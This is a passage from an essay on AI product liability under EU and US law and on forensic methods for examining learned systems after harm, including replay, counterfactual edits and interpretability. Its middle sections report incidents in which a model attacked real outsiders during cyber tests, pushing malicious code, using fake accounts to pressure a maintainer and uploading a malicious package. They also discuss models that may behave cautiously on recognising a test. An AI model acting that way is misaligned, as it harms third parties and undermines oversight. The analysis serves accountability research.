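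Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Neither draft appears to have gone out for comment by early December. For now, a federal judge who receives AI output without an expert must apply the existing rules, including the lenient Rule 901(b)(9) on authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts one scholar's call to abolish that provision. Rule 707 would have kept it but made it insufficient on its own.

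### Europe's product liability law

Rule 707 would govern AI systems as sources of evidence but would not change who pays when one causes an injury. Directive 2024/2853 changes that in Europe. It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, but that courts and lawyers had struggled to apply to software.

The new directive settles that software is a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or over the internet. Its preamble includes AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Information is not a product, so the publisher of a wrong recipe is not liable under these rules. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is software that supplies information, and the same difficulty arose under the line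 that Judge Conway drew in the Character.AI case.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

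Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the directive gives them a right to evidence, along with presumptions that the manufacturer can try to rebut.

### A robot that scalds its owner

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a woman in an EU country buys a household robot that runs on a learned policy. The robot lifts a kettle and pours boiling water over her arm. An inspection finds no broken part. Her claim would go roughly as follows.

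1. *Which law applies.* The robot reached the market after 9 December 2026, so the new rules cover it. If she had bought it in 2025, the old rules would normally apply. A software update that substantially changed the robot in 2027 could bring it under the new ones, because the directive treats such a change as a fresh release.
2. *Whom to sue.* She can sue the robot's manufacturer. If another company trained the policy and supplied it as a component, she can sue that company too.
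3. *Getting the evidence.* She has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as medical records and a video from the kitchen. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Logs and test results would be obvious candidates. If the manufacturer pleads trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees the material, but secrecy is not a reason to refuse the request outright. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
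4. *Presuming a defect.* The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It must also do so if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. Pouring boiling water on the owner is a strong example of an obvious malfunction.
5. *Presuming the cause.* Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the damage is typical of that defect. Scalding is what one would expect from a robot that mishandles kettles.
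6. *If neither presumption is available.* The court can still presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them because of technical complexity, and if she shows that they are likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. She would not have to explain how the policy works or why that makes proof difficult.
7. *The manufacturer's reply.* It can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with a replay of the recorded inputs showing that she had pulled the robot's arm. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the robot was under its control.

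The directive's presumption for withheld evidence is stricter than the American practice described earlier. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom attributed Tesla's failure to find the crash data to negligence and refused to treat the defect as proved. The directive's presumption can apply even if the manufacturer did not withhold the evidence on purpose. But a company can disclose only what it still has, which leaves a serious gap. If the manufacturer overwrote the policy after the accident and kept no copy, the court would have to decide whether that counted as a failure to disclose.

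The court might also be reluctant to order a company to hand over the model's weights. The directive does not mention weights, and a judge could find that the logs were enough, or that letting an outside expert experiment on the model would be disproportionate. The claimant in this example could probably manage without the weights, because she would not have to explain the robot's behaviour if it had obviously malfunctioned.

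A less dramatic failure would be much harder to prove. If a delivery robot brakes half a second later than a careful person would and knocks down a pedestrian, that is not obviously a malfunction, so the pedestrian would need to show that a defect was likely. How much the last presumption helps depends on the country. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that requires only likelihood makes a defect considerably easier to prove. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant there who can show that a defect is likely may have nearly won without the presumption.

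Courts will also have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a learned policy to be. If 100,000 robots each pour ten drinks a day, a fault that injures someone once in every ten million pours would injure about 36 people a year. The manufacturer could argue that its robot was steadier than any waiter. The directive sets no acceptable accident rate, and the presumption for obvious malfunctions depends on the individual accident, not the average rate. That seems fairer to injured people, who can't measure the average, but a manufacturer may have to pay for rare accidents even if its product is safer than the alternative.

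The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect will probably be the most disputed. It depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company tested. Both that standard and the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour count against a manufacturer who argues that no test could have predicted what a learned policy would do in one particular kitchen. Member states may also abolish the defence for some products, so the outcome could differ between countries.

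The directive also differs from Florida law in how it treats other people's mistakes. In *Benavides*, the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, which reduced Tesla's compensatory damages proportionally. Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. On the same findings, Tesla would have owed the two families the full $129 million and could have tried to recover part of it from the driver. It would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive covers only compensation.

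### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill that would replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. Because a directive binds governments and not companies, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline cannot enforce it directly against a manufacturer, though judges there must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

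The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover a lost job or an unfair refusal of credit, so applicants like those suing Workday could not sue under it. It also does not make a company liable for merely operating a defective robot made by someone else.

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by careless use of AI therefore depend on each country's ordinary negligence law, with no EU-wide presumption of causation.

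### The American position

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability is mostly state law, and state courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law helps plaintiffs most where a company would otherwise describe a learned policy as an independent actor. It does not create a presumption of defect, and defendants may still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Florida's failed bill on systems like Autopilot would have taken the opposite approach.

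Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Judges in the Character.AI and ChatGPT suits have to consider case by case whether AI systems are products, and the bill would settle that nationwide.

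Until something like it passes, an American scalded by the same robot would have to rely on her state's law. If that state accepts the malfunction doctrine, she could argue that robots do not ordinarily pour boiling water on people unless something is wrong with them. American discovery might get her more documents than a European court would order. But she would have to rule out other explanations and, as Roland Mracek found with the surgical robot, would probably need to pay an expert to do it.

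## How experts could examine a learned system after it causes harm

An expert hired to find out why a robot hurt someone would probably ask for its source code first, as Michael Barr did with the Camry. If the robot runs on a learned policy, the code will explain much less, because the behaviour lies in the weights. The engineer Andrej Karpathy wrote a public program, llama2.c, that runs Meta's Llama 2 language models. It has about 700 lines, while NASA analysed more than 280,000 in the Camry. The same program can run a tiny model that writes children's stories or one with seven billion weights that can hold a conversation, and a reviewer could understand every line without learning what either model would write.

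### What code review can still find

Experts can still learn from reviewing the ordinary software around a network the way Barr reviewed Toyota's code. Some of this software collects the camera images and passes them to the network. If an image arrived half a second late, the network may have responded correctly to a scene that no longer existed. Other code limits the robot's speed and force, stops it when something comes too close, and takes over if the network fails. A reviewer should check that these safeguards run separately from the network, since Toyota had put all five of its main processor's fail-safe modes inside the task they were meant to guard.

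Experts can find some design defects without examining the network's weights. Suppose a warehouse robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second, and a laser scanner cuts its drive when anything comes within half a metre. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it travels 0.15 metres while reacting and 0.375 while braking, or 0.525 metres in total. It will therefore hit a person standing still in its path unless the network slows it sooner. A plaintiff could prove this from a few lines of code and a brake test.

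Experts can also read the training code, which shows what the developer rewarded. If a robot earned points for every box it moved and lost none for near misses, that choice would be easy to criticise in front of a jury.

The logging code determines what evidence will exist after an accident. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), an AI system's logs can include its inputs, outputs, intermediate reasoning, commands to other software and the replies, times, and error codes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a separate log for each component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's output. If the network sent a stop command to the arm and the motor controller did not execute it, only separate logs would show this.

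To examine the network itself, an expert has to use other methods, and each depends on somebody having kept the right material.

| Method | What someone must have kept | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Weights, the software and settings that ran them, the recorded inputs | Whether the system does the same thing again, and how often |
| Replay with one fact changed | The same, plus a way to edit or simulate the scene | Whether that fact made a difference |
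| Failure rates over similar scenes | Weights and software, a set of realistic scenes, other versions to compare | Whether an available alternative was safer |
| Audit of training data | The data and the records of training | Whether the developer neglected the relevant situation |
| Interpretability | Weights and inputs, with access to the network's internal activity | Which parts of the network influenced the decision |
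| Developer's test records | Reports, version history, earlier incidents | What the developer knew before the injury |

### Running the incident again

Two investigations in 2026 show how replay works, though they concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software) and not robots. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could hack into simulated networks. It runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI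 cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and opened fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer was a real person, but Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so an obvious explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise.

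Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, so they had the model's history summarised at that point.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
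3. They let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the internet's replies so that nobody could come to harm.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

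The experiment is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model attacked because it lacked information about the maintainer. The lack of a prohibition mattered much more. In a lawsuit, the developer could argue that a plain instruction from the user would probably have prevented the attack, and the victim could reply that a safe product should not need such an instruction.

Anthropic had published similar experiments in September 2026 on an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55 per cent when it came one turn earlier, 45 per cent at two turns and 40 per cent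 at three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

An expert who changes "one fact" therefore has to choose where to put it and how to word it, and in this case the choice of position more than doubled the effect. Opposing lawyers will notice that the result can depend on these choices, so it would help if both sides' experts agreed on the edits before running them and reported every version they tried.

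Replay has the advantage of not relying on the system's account of itself. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It withdrew this in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13 per cent of the time in ordinary follow-up questions, and 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets a demanding condition for treating a machine's self-report as evidence: researchers would have to identify the internal state without using the report, and then alter that state while keeping the prompt the same. Asking a chatbot why it did something does not meet this condition, so its answer would be weak evidence in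 court.

For a robot, replay is simplest when the question is about one decision. The expert feeds the recorded images to the policy and looks at the resulting command. But if the policy outputs a different command this time, the recording no longer shows what the camera would have seen next. The expert then needs a simulator to generate those images, and the simulator may be wrong about how a box swings or how well the wheels grip.

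### A warehouse robot breaks a worker's wrist

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm moves boxes in a warehouse. When a worker crouches beside a shelf to pick up a label, the robot swings a box around and breaks her wrist. The company has kept the weights of the robot's model, and the robot has saved its last minute of images and motor commands.

The expert starts by running the policy on the recorded images and comparing the resulting commands with the log. If they match, the preserved weights are very probably the ones the robot was using, and the swing came from the policy's command. If the policy outputs a stop command where the log shows a swing, either someone has supplied the wrong version or the recorded inputs are incomplete. If the log shows a stop command but the arm moved anyway, the fault is probably in the motors or their controller.

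Next comes a changed fact. The manufacturer's expert replaces the crouching worker with a standing one, varies the lighting and her position slightly each time, and runs the scene 3,000 times without a collision. That does not prove that the rate is zero. If the robot really hit a standing worker once in 1,000 times, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The expert can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of clean trials.)

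Whether 1 in 1,000 is reassuring depends on how often robots pass people. If 500 robots each pass a standing worker 40 times a day, a rate just under the limit would still allow nearly 20 collisions a day. The trials also have to differ from one another. If the policy always gives the same output for the same images, replaying one unchanged recording 3,000 times is a single test.

The worker's expert looks for a safer design. The company had another version of the policy, trained on more images of crouching people, and could have installed it before the accident. The expert tests each version on 1,000 variations of the crouching scene. The installed version hits the worker 12 times and the alternative 3 times. If the alternative's three collisions all happened in runs where the installed version also hit her, the alternative avoided nine of the twelve. That would give about a 75 per cent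 chance that it would have avoided her injury, which is above the 50 per cent threshold a civil plaintiff must pass.

The 75 per cent depends on several assumptions, and the manufacturer will attack each of them.

The 75 per cent figure applies only if the collision was of the kind that the replays reproduce. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a slipping gripper caused the injury, which no change of policy would have prevented, the figure drops to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent, the figure drops to 45 per cent and the worker loses on this evidence.

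The observed collision rates also have to be close to the true rates. With only 12 and 3 collisions, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 93 per cent for the chance that the alternative would have avoided the injury. If the expert ran 10,000 variations of each and found 120 and 30 collisions, the estimate would still be 75 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 63 to 83 per cent. Computing time costs little compared with expert witnesses, so a plaintiff who stops at 1,000 variations is taking an unnecessary risk.

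The assumption that the collisions overlap is the least troublesome because it favours the worker least. If the alternative collided in different runs from the installed version, it would have avoided more than nine of the installed version's twelve collisions. The expert can check this by running both versions on the same 1,000 variations and seeing what the alternative does in the twelve where the installed version collided.

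Finally, the alternative has to do as well in a real warehouse as in the simulator. A policy trained in the same simulator that the expert uses for testing may do better there than elsewhere. AISI had a related difficulty with language models. Across 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. The same arithmetic gives a 99.5 per cent chance that the newer model would have avoided an attack. But the newer Anthropic models wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed to the difference, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they had recognised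 a test. Nobody can reliably compute the chance of avoiding harm from those rates without knowing whether that happened.

The comparison also covers only the scene of the accident, where the installed version is known to have failed. A policy that avoids crouching workers might hit more standing ones, or stop so often that people climb round it. To prove that the design as a whole was defective, the worker would need failure rates for all the situations the robot meets, which cost more to produce.

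### Doubling the risk

Courts already use this arithmetic in toxic-exposure cases. Suppose an illness strikes 3 in 1,000 people who were not exposed to a chemical and 12 in 1,000 people who were. The exposure quadrupled the risk, so three-quarters of the cases among exposed people are in excess of what would have happened anyway. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, the excess share is 1 − 1/R, which is more than one half when R is more than two. Many American judges have therefore asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. In 1995, when the *Daubert* case came back from the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit required the families to show that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects.

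Critics of this test point out that a particular patient may differ from the average person in the study. A heavy smoker with lung cancer, for example, differs from a non-smoker who breathed the same chemical. Epidemiologists such as Sander Greenland add that the formula can understate the chance of causation if an exposure makes people ill earlier than they otherwise would have been.

These objections are weaker against the robot replays. Both versions of the policy face the same worker in the same aisle, so the two groups have fewer hidden differences. A broken wrist is also not an illness that the robot merely brought forward. But unlike the toxic-exposure studies, which counted real patients, the replays counted simulated collisions. A judge who accepts the doubling test for chemicals has good reason to accept it here if someone has checked the simulator against real robots.

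### Training data and test records

An audit of the training data could also support the worker's case. If only 300 of the two million images of people used to train the policy showed someone crouching, the jury could conclude that the company had neglected a common posture. Linking that gap to the accident is harder, because how training examples shape a network's choices "remains unclear" (*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, 2026).

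Anthropic had this difficulty with its own models. It searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning in the PyPI incident but did not find a definitive root cause. It learned more from an experiment in which adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the behaviour on a separate test. In the warehouse case, the equivalent would be to retrain the policy with more images of crouching people and replay the accident. That is expensive for an outsider, but the company in this example had already done it when it made the alternative version.

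The developer's test records matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew. If its testers had seen the arm hit a crouching dummy and the company shipped the robot anyway, the worker could argue recklessness. If they had used only standing dummies, she could argue that the testing was careless, although the company could truthfully say it had no warning. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. If lawyers directed the tests, as Workday's did, a court may never see the records.

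### Tracing a decision inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. A common technique is to switch off part of the network, or replace its activity with activity recorded on a different input, and see whether the output changes. In the warehouse case, an expert might find a group of units that respond to people but were barely active when the worker crouched. If raising their activity makes the arm stop in replay, that is evidence that the network did not detect her. If the units were already active, the network detected her and the arm swung anyway. The difference could matter, because a company might blame a missed person on poor lighting but would find it harder to excuse a robot that detected someone and kept going.

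*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes several tests for an explanation of how a system's components produce a behaviour. The explanation should attribute the behaviour to the right components, account for most of it, and remain stable when researchers change incidental choices such as the random starting point or the phrasing of the input. The components should also be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. Finally, people should be able to understand the explanation.

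Recent experiments suggest that instability is a serious weakness in explanations of a model's behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran more than 7,500 defensible analyses of the same model's behaviour on the same task. Two analyses picked at random gave different explanations 73 per cent of the time, against a limit of 20 per cent set in advance. The most common explanation, from 41 per cent of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to the early layers of the network, and the next, from 28 per cent, attributed it to the late layers. Two honest experts could therefore both follow accepted practice and reach contradictory conclusions. A judge applying *Daubert*, who considers error rates and standards, should be reluctant to let either of them tell a jury where in the network the decision was made.

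It is also hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, and score each candidate by how closely it reproduces what the full network does. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that this score sometimes favoured the one that did worse on new examples. In one group of these misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse. That average covers only misranked pairs, so it does not show how often the score misranks circuits. An expert who reported only the best-scoring circuit could therefore have discarded a better one.

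Some newer tools describe a network's internal activity in ordinary sentences, which would be attractive in a courtroom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a description counts as an explanation only if some check could prove it wrong. It cites a 2018 finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods gave the same output after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Such a method can't be explaining the model, however convincing its output looks. Anthropic used one of these tools on the PyPI incident and cautioned that it can "confabulate". The company gave more weight to findings when a second tool pointed to the same concepts, but still described the evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state as weak.

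Interpretability evidence would therefore be most useful to a court if it were a prediction that experts can test by replay. For example, an expert can test the claim that the network ignores people below waist height by adding such people to the replayed scene and counting the collisions.

### Random outputs, updates and lost inputs

All these methods get harder if the system's output is partly random. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted draw, and some robot policies choose movements in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. When the researchers replayed the incident from points in the record, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped only by luck. A system can also misbehave once and then behave well in replays, so a manufacturer whose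 robot does nothing wrong in ten replays has not shown that it did nothing wrong in the warehouse. Recording the random numbers the system used would let an expert repeat the original run much more closely.

Updates are a bigger threat because they can destroy the evidence. The warehouse robot might download a new policy the night after the accident and overwrite the old one. Keeping a copy is cheap. The company can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and give it to an outsider each time it updates its robots. An expert could then use the hash to check that the preserved copy is the right one. The reviewers of TrueAllele in *Ellis* had no such assurance that the program they could run came from the code they were reading.

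The inputs are easier to lose than the weights. Four cameras recording at five megabits a second each produce about 150 megabytes a minute, so a robot can easily keep a rolling minute and save it when the arm hits something. That doesn't help if nobody notices the harm until later. For agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident, and as much as possible of the text available to the model at each step. It refers to keeping logs for at least six months, and describes collecting, versioning and storing this information efficiently as an open research problem. Six months would not have been enough in *Benavides*, where the first family sued two years after the crash.

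### Cost and the only copy

The machine time needed for replays depends on the length of each run. Three thousand runs of a twenty-second warehouse scene take about 17 hours on one machine at normal speed. The hacking runs that Anthropic examined lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so 3,000 full replays at 20 hours each would take nearly seven years. Investigators can save most of this time by starting just before the harmful act, as both AISI and Anthropic did. But Anthropic warned that a model restarted halfway may misbehave partly because it is continuing its earlier recorded behavior, so this shortcut can make the system look more dangerous than it would be from a fresh start.

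The company usually holds the only copy of the weights and most of the records, and it may not know what it has. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search was incomplete, and in August staff found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Tesla's search for its crash data had failed in much the same way, and in both cases the missing material was found because outsiders were involved.

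An outside expert can experiment on a system's weights without taking them away. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. METR's agreement with Anthropic covered the PyPI incident and three others. It gave METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to transcripts, and allowed staff to share confidential information with METR. A court could order a similar arrangement, in which an expert supplies test scenes and the company runs them on its own computers. But Anthropic agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and a company facing a large verdict may be less forthcoming. The protective order would therefore have to specify who chooses the scenes and who checks the hash, and let the expert run unannounced tests so that nobody can tune the system to them beforehand.

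### Should the law require models that people can understand?

Some scholars think developers should use models that people can read, so that courts would not have to depend on these methods. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation produced separately from a model cannot be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Her main example was predicting re-arrest, where a few rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts used.

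Others would require an explanation before a court admits the evidence, without prescribing the type of model. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites several sources for the view that explainability is necessary because a court has to know how a system reached its conclusion and how certain it was. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) puts more emphasis on disclosure, arguing that a court cannot properly assess an algorithm until someone reveals its design, its data and how it was validated. It also argues that many AI tools could fail *Daubert* without thorough independent validation.

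The philosopher Alex John London defended outcome testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. Juan Durán and colleagues have similarly argued that a court can be justified in relying on a forensic AI's output if the process behind it is reliable. The Third Circuit's reasoning about TrueAllele in *Anderson* was close to this.

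Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model works as well as an opaque one, as with predicting re-arrest, and where the result is hard to test because each decision concerns one person and the truth may never be known. It is much weaker for the warehouse robot. No short list of rules can guide a robot to pick up boxes from camera images as well as a trained network can, so a legal requirement for readable models would for now effectively ban many useful robots. Also, the question in the worker's lawsuit is whether a safer version would have prevented her wrist injury, and the replays provide direct evidence on that.

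Outcome testing also has a weakness, because somebody has to think of the right scene to test. In this example the accident supplied the scene, but beforehand the manufacturer could have run thousands of successful tests without ever making a dummy crouch. Interpretability could help find such scenes, even if its explanations are too unstable to put before a jury. A hint that the network responds weakly to people near the floor would take only a few hours of replays to check.
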